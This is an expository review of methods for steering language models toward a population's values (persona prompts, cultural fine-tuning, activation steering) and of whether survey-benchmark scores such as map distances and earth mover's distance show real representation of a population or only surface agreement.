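# Verifying value-steering in language models: benchmark agreement and the real representation of a population

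## How models are steered toward a population's values and how success is scored

Value-steering is any method that moves the values a language model expresses toward a chosen target, such as one country's survey answers. Researchers use it because unsteered models tend to answer questions about religion, family or trust much as people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries do. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) make a typical claim of success in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, whose later version covers OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o ten survey questions and placed its answers on a map of the world's cultures, 4.10 units from Jordan. When they told it to answer as a person born and living in Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36.

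Whether this made GPT-4o represent Jordanians in any fuller sense depends on the survey, steering method and scoring rule used to produce that number.

### The survey and the map

The human answers that models are compared with usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey in which interviewers put the same questions to national samples. Its seventh wave collected answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). *Self-Alignment* (2024) lists the survey's thirteen question headings, which include happiness, social trust, corruption, migration, security, religious values and political participation. For example, respondents rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10, and say whether men make better political leaders than women. The fixed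 answer options are a large part of the survey's appeal to people who test language models, because a model can reply in the same format and nobody has to interpret free text.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a two-axis map based on ten items: happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, willingness to sign petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, an index of material against "post-material" priorities, and an index of whether children should learn independence or obedience. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority,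 to secular values.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses in the Integrated Values Surveys, which join the WVS to its European counterpart. They first turned each answer into a standard score: subtract the average of all respondents on that item and divide by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point item and a two-point item count on the same footing. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sums of the ten scores along which respondents differ most, and a rotation of the axes makes each sum depend mainly on a few items. The map keeps two sums, PC1 and PC2, and rescales them:

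$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC2 - 0.01$$

A country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates, taken first within each survey year and then across years. The same calculation, using the human averages, standard deviations and weights, converts the model's ten answers into one point. The model's error is the straight-line distance from that point to the country's position.

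The two components account for 39 per cent of the variation among respondents, so the map leaves out most of what distinguishes one respondent from another. Because the map reduces ten numbers to two, quite different sets of answers can produce the same position. A model could give answers that are too devout on God and too permissive on abortion, and if the two errors cancel, its distance to the country will be close to zero.

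Two other schemes are common in this literature. Shalom Schwartz's theory sorts the goals that guide people's lives into ten basic values, such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle by which support each other and which conflict. Geert Hofstede's scheme describes national cultures on six dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and acceptance of unequal power. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the Hofstede scheme's 24 questions in twenty languages.

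### Persona prompting

Persona prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. The experimenter writes an instruction that gives the model an identity, adds the survey question with its answer options, and records the reply. In the style of Tao and colleagues, slightly reworded, a prompt reads:

> Answer as an average person who was born in Thailand and lives in Thailand. All in all, how happy are you? Reply with one number and no explanation: 1 for very happy, 2 for quite happy, 3 for not very happy, 4 for not at all happy.

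The unsteered version leaves out Thailand but is otherwise the same. Because small changes in wording can change an answer, the researchers asked every question in ten variants, using terms such as "typical person" and "individual", and averaged the resulting points.

With the instruction, GPT-4o's average distance across 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell for 71 per cent of them. For Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so GPT-4o's answers were closer to Finland's without the instruction.

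Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with a shorter opening that casts the model as a citizen of the country. They then had a program rewrite the prompt to minimise the map distance. In most settings, the program's prompts came closer to the target than the hand-written one. A low distance is weaker evidence for the program's prompts, because the program was searching for prompts that minimise it.

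Prompts can also describe the person in far more detail. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, write the prompt as an interview in which the respondent has already given the year, country, age, sex, education, employment and marital status, and the model fills in the next answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, build their profiles from the survey results. Their Indian persona, Aarav, thinks one needs to be careful with people, considers God very important and is very proud of his nationality, all of which are map items. Because the prompt gives the model a rough version of the average Indian answers, a test that repeated the survey questions would mostly check whether the model can find those answers in its prompt. Dang and colleagues mainly score answers to everyday dilemmas instead,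 which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Cultural fine-tuning

Cultural fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. The trainers collect questions, pair them with the target population's answers, and adjust the model until it gives those answers with high probability. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, set a pattern that later work has copied. They chose 50 WVS questions and had GPT-4 rephrase each one. A filter then removed rephrasings that strayed too far from the original meaning, and every surviving version kept the original target answer. Two records for the same question look like this:

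| Part of the record | Arabic culture | English-speaking culture |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well | You are an English chatbot that knows English very well |
| Question | Do you agree that men make better political leaders than women? | Do you agree that men make better political leaders than women? |
| Target answer | Strongly agree | Disagree |

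"Arabic culture" here means the averaged answers of respondents in Jordan and Iraq. Each record holds a single answer and omits the views of Jordanians and Iraqis who disagree with it, so a model that learned these records perfectly would answer a given question the same way every time. Czolgowski and Iyasele also train on one answer per question, the most common one in the group. Other researchers train on the full shares of answers in a country or subgroup, so their data at least includes the disagreement.

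Training a model towards a group's values now takes little computing power. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Czolgowski and Iyasele needed fewer than 1,200 training pairs and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. They trained Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the answers of the five American demographic groups it matched worst, using 236 questions unrelated to religion. They then asked it how important God is. The distance between its answers and the human answers shrank for all five groups, by 16.8 per cent on average. The model cannot have memorised the answer, because the test question was not in the training data, but one question is limited evidence. The same method failed on the smaller Qwen3-4B, which moved further from the survey answers for four of the five Chinese groups they trained for.

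### Activation steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs. It needs no retraining, and the experimenter can switch it off.

Dang and colleagues show the procedure on three small open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They began with 600 dilemmas, which another model had drafted from the ten map items. In one example a company wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. To find a direction, they ran each training dilemma through the model twice, once with the option at the secular or self-expression end of an axis and once with the option at the opposite end. They recorded the activations both times and subtracted one from the other. The average of these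 differences is the steering vector $v$. During a test, the activation $h$ at a chosen layer becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and a negative value reverses it. They kept the four layers at which a trial push changed the answers most. For $\alpha$ they took the value that brought the model nearest to the target country on a separate batch of dilemmas.

India enters the method only when the experimenters choose $\alpha$, and through the prompt if they combine the two methods, because the vector contains nothing about any country. With Aarav's profile in the prompt, Qwen-3-4B's map distance to India fell from 3.59 to 2.40 on dilemmas not used in tuning. Adding the vector as well brought it down to 0.63. With both the profile and the vector, Llama-3.2-3B's distance fell only from 2.45 to 1.86.

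Moving a model along one axis of the map with the vector alone also moved it along the other axis, by 72 to 81 per cent as much. Some of this spillover may reflect the human data, since the two axes correlate across real countries ($r = 0.474$), but an experimenter cannot easily make a model more secular without also changing its position on the other axis.

### Reading an answer

A population's answers to a survey question form a marginal distribution, which is the share of people who choose each option, regardless of how they answer other questions. To compare a model with the population, the experimenter also needs the model's share of answers for each option.

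One way to measure how a model's answers to a multiple-choice question are distributed is to read its token probabilities, which takes only one run. Before writing anything, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the options are lettered A to D, the experimenter takes the probabilities of those four letters and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the letters get 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over other tokens. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.80 gives shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

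The other way is to have the model answer each question many times and count the results. This requires setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, above zero. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked each question 100 times per persona at a temperature of 0.7. da Silva and colleagues used the same temperature, but drew one answer for each real respondent's profile and dropped any demographic group with fewer than 20 valid replies. Tao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time. Their method yields a typical answer but no spread, so it can show how far GPT-4o is from the average Jordanian, but not whether it reproduces the disagreements among Jordanians.

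Practical limits often determine whether researchers read token probabilities or collect written answers. Da Silva and colleagues could not obtain usable token probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so they had to sample answers. But models can refuse to give a written answer. When Dang and colleagues asked the survey questions directly, Llama refused 10 per cent of them under a short persona and 30 per cent under the detailed one. They therefore made the model choose between options A and B and read the two token probabilities. This eliminates refusals, but it records a preference even where the model would have declined to state one.

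### Scoring the match

With two distributions in hand, the usual yardstick is the normalized earth mover's distance. For a question with $K$ ordered options, let $P_k$ be the share of survey respondents who chose one of the first $k$ options, and $Q_k$ the same running total for the model. The distance $D$ is then

$$D = \frac{|P_1-Q_1| + |P_2-Q_2| + \dots + |P_{K-1}-Q_{K-1}|}{K-1}$$

The measure is the sum of the gaps between the survey's and the model's running totals of shares at each option, divided by the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other. For example, on a four-point item, the survey shares might be 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and the model's 20, 30, 30 and 20.

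| Option | Survey share | Model share | Survey total so far | Model total so far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gaps add up to 50 points, or 0.5. Dividing by three gives a distance of 0.167, and subtracting that from one gives a score of 0.833. The name comes from picturing the shares as heaps of earth. Turning the survey's heaps into the model's means moving 10 per cent of the earth three steps, from option 4 to option 1, and another 10 per cent two steps, from option 4 to option 2. Multiplying each share by its steps gives 0.3 plus 0.2, which is also 0.5. The method suits ordered scales because a near miss ("quite happy" for "very happy") lowers the score less than a reversal.

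A model that picked its answers at random, 25 per cent for each option, would also score 0.833 on this item, with gaps of 15, 20 and 15 points. Boelaert and colleagues, whose survey design da Silva and colleagues reuse, sorted distances into five quality bands, and a distance of 0.167, which gives a score of 0.833, falls in the second worst. Scoring rules can also disagree. The average survey answer in the example is exactly 3, so a model that always replied "3" would be perfect by a comparison of averages but have an earth mover's score of only 0.733.

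On the question about God, 37 per cent of American men aged 30 to 49 with a mid-level education chose 10, the top of the scale. Bielik-11B, when given that persona, answered 5 in 90 per cent of its replies, and the distance between its answers and the men's was 0.365. Fine-tuning clearly improved the distance, to 0.289, but the match was still poor.

Centre alignment applies the same score to averages, measuring how close the model's average answer distribution is to that of the whole target population. Da Silva and colleagues used it on six open models of roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters, fine-tuned with the CultureLLM recipe and with all four test questions held out. Mexican fine-tuning raised centre alignment within Mexico by 0.038 on average, while a separate score that also accounts for differences between demographic groups fell by 0.010. German fine-tuning did not raise centre alignment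 within Germany, and in the runs with sampled answers it moved the models away from the German centre by 0.087.

### What a score can be evidence of

Two terms from psychological testing help describe what might be wrong with a good score. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A scale that shows 70 kilograms every time is reliable, but its reading is not a valid measure of physical fitness, however often it is repeated. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, state that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

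These scores can be unreliable or invalid. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone of the prompt alone shifted the small model Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, compared with GPT-4o's average gain of 0.85 from persona prompting. To test validity, Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. The survey answers were significantly related to the choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten items. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in ordinary use, even though such answers correlate with behaviour in people.

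People disagree about whether a steered model that scores closer to a country represents its people or only matches their answers to the benchmark's questions. Some take the gains as evidence of representation, because a model that moves toward the right answers for many different populations must be drawing on something true about them. Critics reply that steering only produces a match on the benchmark's questions, which does not extend to differences within the population, new questions or behaviour. Others hold that even a model that matched the survey completely would not represent the people, because representing them takes more than resembling their answers.

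## The view that benchmark gains are evidence of representation

Some people take the gains as evidence of representation because of how language models learn. Many kinds of people wrote the training text, and what they wrote about God, wages or immigrants varies with who they are. A model that predicts such text well must have learned some of these connections. On this view, steering mainly selects one of the many outlooks the model has already learned, and a better survey score shows that it selected the right one.

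### Algorithmic fidelity

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named this idea and ran an early large test of it on OpenAI's GPT-3. They define algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. A model with correct averages can still have low fidelity, for example if it gets the Republican share of the vote right but assigns those votes to the wrong people.

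They propose four criteria:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's texts from human ones.
2. Readers can infer from a text the background that the prompt described.
3. The text follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They set no pass mark for any of these, and ask instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

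Their method, silicon sampling, deals with the fact that internet text over-represents some kinds of people. For every respondent in a real survey, the researchers write a short first-person backstory and let the model complete it. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a background, the estimate is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The survey supplies $P(B)$, the share of people with each background, so the model supplies only $P(V \mid B)$, how people with that background vote. The total can therefore be right even if GPT-3 badly misestimates how many Americans are old or devout.

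In the first of three studies, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. When 2,873 people judged the lists, they took 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be human. They guessed the writer's political allegiance correctly for 60.1 per cent of the human lists and 52.8 per cent of GPT-3's. Random guessing would be correct for 33 per cent.

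The second study compared GPT-3's votes with those that respondents reported in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The correlations were 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. The 2020 figure is the most impressive, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and could not have contained the result. But the backstories included the respondent's party and ideology, and the vote of someone who describes himself as a strong Republican is easy to predict. Among independents, the correlations were 0.31 for 2012, 0.41 for 2016 and 0.02 for 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are the hardest voters for anyone to predict.

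The third study gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and asked for the twelfth. For each pair of questions, the researchers measured how strongly the answers were associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The associations in GPT-3's answers were weak or strong for the same pairs as in the human data. The average difference was only −0.026, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average.

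*Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) draws the practical consequence that, if fidelity is high, beliefs elicited from the model will generalise to real people. Argyle and colleagues claim this only for groups, and do not expect a simulated respondent to match the individual it is based on. Their evidence also covers only American politics, which a model trained mostly on English text should know a great deal about.

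### The argument from held-out answers

Applied to value-steering, the argument has three premises and an inference:

1. The survey sampled real people, so its results measure something true of the population.
2. The steered model predicts those results.
3. It does so even for questions or groups that played no part in the steering.
4. The best explanation is that the model has learned something about the population.

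The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A model fine-tuned on Jordanian answers to 50 questions could store them and score perfectly on those questions, but the stored answers would not help it with a fifty-first. To predict that answer, the model needs some knowledge of how opinions are related, for example that people who rate God as very important tend to disapprove of divorce. Researchers therefore hold questions or countries out of the training data and score the model on those.

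A model can still succeed on held-out items without representing the population. Populations resemble each other, so a model that has learned how survey respondents generally answer will do fairly well on Jordan without having learned anything specific to Jordan. A held-out question may also be close to a rephrasing of one in the training set. The survey's results are public, so the model's pretraining data may include them. Researchers can easily check the first explanation by putting the wrong country in the prompt and measuring how much the score drops.

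### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, ran this check on seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They trained on 150 WVS questions in 46 countries. For testing they kept back the survey's questions on politics and government, along with two groups of countries, one of them African. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey and the model,

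$$L = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the share of respondents who chose option $i$ and $Q_i$ is the model's probability for it. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical. The scores below, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, use a related measure of similarity on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Before training | After training, random country in prompt | After training, right country in prompt |
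|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

On average, training raised the score by 0.210, and 0.173 of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. So about four-fifths of the gain came from learning how survey respondents answer in general, or from learning to spread probability over the options. The remaining 0.037 depends on the country, though this is a low estimate because the random country will sometimes resemble the right one.

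Still, this small remainder is good evidence for the view. The model had trained on no African country's answers, yet naming the right country instead of a random one improved its result by 0.055 on the training questions. Any information it had about Kenya or Tunisia must have come from its original training, which is consistent with the argument. In all seven models, naming the right country also made more difference after the later training (0.015 to 0.037) than before it (0.014 at most). For Llama, the advantage shrank to 0.021 on new questions in the training countries.

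The size of the headline gain also depends on the starting point. The same Llama model without assistant training already scored 0.765 and rose only to 0.812.

Cao and colleagues then tested the trained models on Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. For ten countries, Llama's similarity score rose from 0.617 to 0.767, and it picked the most common answer 56 per cent of the time, up from 47. This rules out the possibility that the model learned only the WVS's own questions. However, the comparison lacks the country swap, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was specific to the countries. Cao and colleagues advise against using such models in place of surveys today. The models' predictions vary less from country to country than real answers do, and the trained models can do nothing except predict survey answers.

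CultureLLM uses a test further removed from its training data. Li and colleagues reasoned that people's attitudes generally agree with their behaviour, so a model trained on a culture's survey answers should also judge other matters as members of that culture do. They tested their nine culture-specific versions of GPT-3.5 on 59 datasets in nine languages, mostly for detecting offensive, hateful or abusive comments. The fine-tuned models beat ordinary GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average, with no obvious improvement in Korean. With Llama-2-70B as the starting model, the gain was 2.17 per cent.

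None of the 59 datasets contains survey answers, so memorised answers cannot explain the gain directly. But ordinary GPT-3.5 sometimes gave no judgement on a comment without more context, while the fine-tuned versions usually gave a definite answer. Training a model to give short, definite answers could by itself raise its score at classifying comments. Training on a different culture's answers and checking whether the gain disappears would separate this effect from cultural knowledge. The tests also don't show whether the Arabic model predicts Arab respondents' answers to new survey questions. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) later found that training on WVS answers alone can make cultures look alike and interfere with factual knowledge.

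Czolgowski and Iyasele found that after Bielik-11B was trained on American groups, the five groups it matched worst were all elderly and Chinese. A gain for the targeted groups therefore doesn't mean the model has become better at representing people in general.

### Steering by prompt

Persona prompting has an advantage as evidence because nobody fits the model to the target population's answers. Every survey question is held out in that sense, although the published results may have been in the model's training text. If the model's answers move toward those of Jordanians when the prompt mentions Jordan, the information was already in the model.

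Tao and colleagues found that country prompts helped newer models more. The average map distance fell from 2.39 to 2.11 for GPT-3, but from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4. They connect this with the idea that language models are compressed versions of human culture. With country prompts, GPT-4o's average distance was still 1.57, about the same as the distance between the unprompted model and Uruguay. The prompt also did harm for countries other than Finland. GPT-4o's distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48, and its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. If the model had an accurate picture of the Swiss, naming Switzerland in the prompt should not move it two units further from them.

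Asking in the local language is another way to bring out what the model has learned from a population's own texts. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested this on 144 WVS questions with eight models and ten countries in which the survey used a single language. The local language improved the match in over 82 per cent of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score across models rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the researchers switched from English to Chinese. An English prompt telling the model to pretend to be Chinese scored about the same (0.836), and combining the two gave 0.859.

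GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, gained almost nothing from the language once it had the persona. Its score rose from 0.895 to 0.898 for China and stayed at 0.913 for Germany. The country swap would also test whether Chinese prompts move the models toward Germany. If they did, the gain would not be due to Chinese opinion.

Liu and colleagues asked each model to state the percentage of people choosing each option. This tests what the model can report about Chinese opinion, not whether it answers as Chinese people do. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite earlier work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models described a group's opinions accurately but failed to reproduce the same distribution when they answered as one respondent at a time. An accurate description is enough to support the claim that the model contains information about the group, but not to show that the steered model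 behaves like a sample of the group.

### Value personas and corrected answers

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) replaced the country's name, a crude instruction, with the values of real respondents. To simulate Ghana, the researchers sampled people from the Ghanaian survey and turned each person's answers to the ten map items into short descriptions beginning with "You". The model then answered other WVS questions, such as how much it trusted the police or whether bribery was justifiable, once for each persona, and the researchers averaged the results.

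The test covered ten countries and a dozen models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answer better than a country label or a demographic profile did. The gains were largest for poorly represented countries such as Ghana. Adding the respondent's nationality to the persona helped only a little.

This tests whether the model has learned which opinions go together, since the persona doesn't directly mention the police or bribery. But some of the test questions are much closer to the persona. For example, a description that covers the importance of God reveals a lot about the importance of religion. Most of the model's information about Ghana in this design also comes from Ghanaians' survey answers. The model supplies the links between those answers and the ones it predicts, and those links might be much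 the same in every country. The comparison was only with other prompts, so it doesn't show whether a simple statistical model using the same ten answers would have done as well.

Even with value personas, the answers were far less varied than those of real people. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature $T$, which flattens the distribution but also shifts its average. Suppose a model gives the three options on a scale 80, 19 and 1 per cent, for an average of 1.21. At a temperature of 2, the shares become roughly 63, 30 and 7, and the average rises to 1.44. Abels and colleagues add a second factor to prevent this:

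$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's original probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's position on the scale, and $\beta$ is set to restore the original average. $T$ was chosen for each question using human answers to all the other questions. The corrected spread was much closer to the human one, but the correction came from survey data, so it can't count as information the model already contained about disagreement within a country.

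The same problem is more serious for *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), which fits a regression to bring a model's answer shares closer to human ones without changing the model. If a model tends to give 60 per cent where the survey found 25 per cent, the regression learns to lower such figures. In tests on held-out questions from three surveys, using 15 models, the correction improved the match in 94.8 per cent of settings, by 16.3 per cent on average. One to ten example distributions were usually enough to fit it.

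The argument's third premise would make this strong evidence, but the scores suggest that the correction often discards the model's answers. For WVS questions asked without a persona, the paper's main results give 15 corrected scores, and nine of them, from four models, are exactly 80.3 per cent. Different models would be unlikely to get the same score if their answers still affected it. Most likely the regression turned their answers into nearly the same flat distribution, which is a safe guess for almost any group.

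Other results support the same conclusion. Telling the model which group to imitate did not consistently improve the match, and applying the same correction to every group raised the match for some and lowered it for others. Averaged over five models, the match for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1 per cent, while the match for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6 per cent. Prediction on held-out questions is therefore evidence of representation only when the prediction depends on the population.

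### Reconstructing an election

All these tests use surveys as the standard. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) instead compares models with the official result of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. It describes each of 3,880 respondents from a representative survey to four OpenAI models in Czech, using ten characteristics such as age, education, district, household income and interest in politics. It leaves out party and ideology, which Argyle and colleagues included.

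For each person, the model gave a probability of voting and a probability for each party among those who vote. Multiplying the two gives that person's contribution. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of voting and a 50 per cent chance of choosing ANO, the populist party that drew many older and less educated voters, adds 0.3 of a vote to ANO. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the total gives the simulated result:

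$$\hat V_p = \frac{\sum_i P(\text{voted} \mid i)\,P(p \mid i)}{\sum_q \sum_i P(\text{voted} \mid i)\,P(q \mid i)}$$

where $i$ runs over respondents, $p$ is the party in question and $q$ runs over all parties.

The best models missed the parties' official shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, which is comparable to good pre-election polls. But the models' training text ran to 2023 or 2024, well after the election. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, its average error was 0.5 points, so the simulation was less accurate on the totals than the model's recall.

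Neruda and colleagues instead base their argument on how support for different parties varied together. In GPT-4o's simulated votes, support for SPOLU and for the Pirates and Mayors, two coalitions opposed to ANO, was positively correlated across the profiles (0.76). Support for ANO and for the Pirates and Mayors was negatively correlated (−0.81). The same blocs appear in real municipal results and in a separate study of how voters moved between parties. Memorized national totals would not produce this pattern.

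Remembering articles about who votes for whom might explain the gains, as Neruda and colleagues acknowledge. They call voting an unusually easy case, since the press discusses elections in these terms. People who take benchmark gains as evidence of representation can accept this, because a model that has learned from journalism and research about Czech voters, and can apply what it learned to thousands of individual profiles, does contain information about that population. The result is harder to extend to subjects that few people write about, such as trust in institutions, which the same survey covers but the study did not test.

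In the American study, GPT-3 could not have been trained on the 2020 result, but the prompts included each voter's party. The Czech study left party out of the prompts, but the OpenAI models it tested could have been trained on the election result. A stronger test would use profiles without political labels and an election later than the training text. Neruda and colleagues covered only one election and one company's models.

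### The modest version

Many of these researchers make a weaker claim than the full argument would allow. They say a steered model may be good enough to estimate a population's averages without standing in for its people. Similarly, insurers use life tables to estimate how many seventy-year-olds will die next year, but nobody supposes that the tables represent those people in any further sense.

Argyle and colleagues suggest using silicon samples to try out question wording and find promising relationships before paying for human respondents. Their word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3. Neruda and colleagues offer their method for exploring what a model has absorbed, not for forecasting. Abels and colleagues say simulated answers should not replace public consultation or inform high-stakes decisions.

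The modest version is easier to defend because it needs no claim about what the model has learned. A flat guess or a regression is welcome if it makes the estimate more accurate. The error only has to be small enough for the purpose. An average error of 2.5 points per party may be fine for describing who supports whom, but it is too large to call a close election.

Its weak point is that researchers have to know the size of the error. They can calculate it for countries and questions that a survey has already covered, where they need the model least. For a new question in a country without a survey, they have to assume the error is about as large as elsewhere. Cao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their models did worse on new questions than on new countries.

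## The view that steering produces surface agreement

Critics accept most of these results but dispute the argument's last step, that knowledge of the population best explains a steered model's good scores. In their view, steering often produces only surface agreement, a match on the benchmark's questions that doesn't extend beyond them. A model might reach the same scores by matching the share of people who give each answer while misrepresenting the individuals, by copying a group's reputation, or by reproducing memorized published results. Researchers can also inflate a score by trying many settings and reporting the best.

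### The same shares, different people

Suppose half of a country's people support a wealth tax and half support stricter border controls. These two figures don't show whether the same people support both.

| Share of people who support | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Only the wealth tax | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Only border controls | 0% | 50% | 25% |
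| Neither policy | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| **Wealth tax in total** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Border controls in total** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A party that offered both policies would fully satisfy half the voters in Country A and none in Country B. Yet a model meant to represent Country A that answered like Country B would get a perfect score on both questions, because the earth mover's distance compares shares one question at a time.

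Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The problem gets worse as the survey gets longer. Ten yes-or-no questions allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of answers, so a full description of the population takes 1,023 independent numbers, and the ten marginal distributions supply only ten. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, use a similar example of two policies to argue that matching the shares is "a low bar for success" and that a model should also reproduce which opinions go together.

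Some tests of structure have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues score structure by taking each demographic group's average answers and checking which averages rise and fall together from group to group. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, prove that this score stays the same if someone shuffles the answers to each question separately among a group's respondents. The shuffle preserves the share of respondents giving each answer, and therefore the group's averages, but each respondent's set of answers no longer describes a real person.

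To see how much this matters, Kumagae and Kaneko created artificial respondents by drawing each answer at random according to the share of real people in the respondent's group who gave it. On American WVS data, these respondents got a structure score of 0.994, where 1 is perfect. Two random halves of the real respondents, compared with each other, got 0.995. The score is still useful for comparing groups, but it can't show whether any simulated person holds a realistic set of opinions.

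Underdetermination shows only that a steered model can score well and still misrepresent the population. Researchers can investigate whether steered models actually do this by comparing combinations of answers. GPT-3 did fairly well on pairs of answers in the test by Argyle and colleagues, though its prompt contained the respondent's other answers. The three countries are interchangeable for someone who only wants to know how many people support a wealth tax.

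### Copying a group's public image

Much of the text about Jordanians or Republicans in a model's training data was written by outsiders. A model prompted to answer as a Republican may therefore reproduce what outsiders say about Republicans. Text written by group members doesn't fully solve this, because what people think their group values can differ from what they value themselves.

The economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues proposed a formula for how such images go wrong. It builds on the "kernel of truth" idea that stereotypes start from a real difference between groups and exaggerate it. If $\mu_1$ is the group's true average and $\mu_2$ is the average of the group people contrast it with, the predicted average is

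$$\hat\mu_1 = (1+\gamma)\,\mu_1 - \gamma\,\mu_2$$

where $\gamma$ measures the exaggeration and is zero for an accurate prediction. Suppose support for some policy averages 60 points in one group and 40 in the other, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The prediction for the first group is $1.5 \times 60 - 0.5 \times 40 = 70$. For the second it is $1.5 \times 40 - 0.5 \times 60 = 30$. The gap has doubled from 20 to 40 points, and in general it grows by a factor of $1 + 2\gamma$. But if the groups are equally large, the average of the whole population is still 50, so a check on the national average finds nothing wrong. If the first group made up 70 per cent of the population, the average would move only from 54 to 58.

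Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, estimated $\gamma$ for six models. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, such as whether government or private insurance should cover medical costs. Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7. The models and a set of human respondents then placed each party on the same scale.

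The human respondents exaggerated the differences between the parties, with an average $\gamma$ of 0.44. All six models exaggerated them more, with averages from 0.59 for Llama3-8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. A $\gamma$ of 0.44 nearly doubles the gap, and a $\gamma$ of 1.66 more than quadruples it. On a questionnaire about moral values, $\gamma$ was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.90 for five of the models and −0.33 for Llama3-8B.

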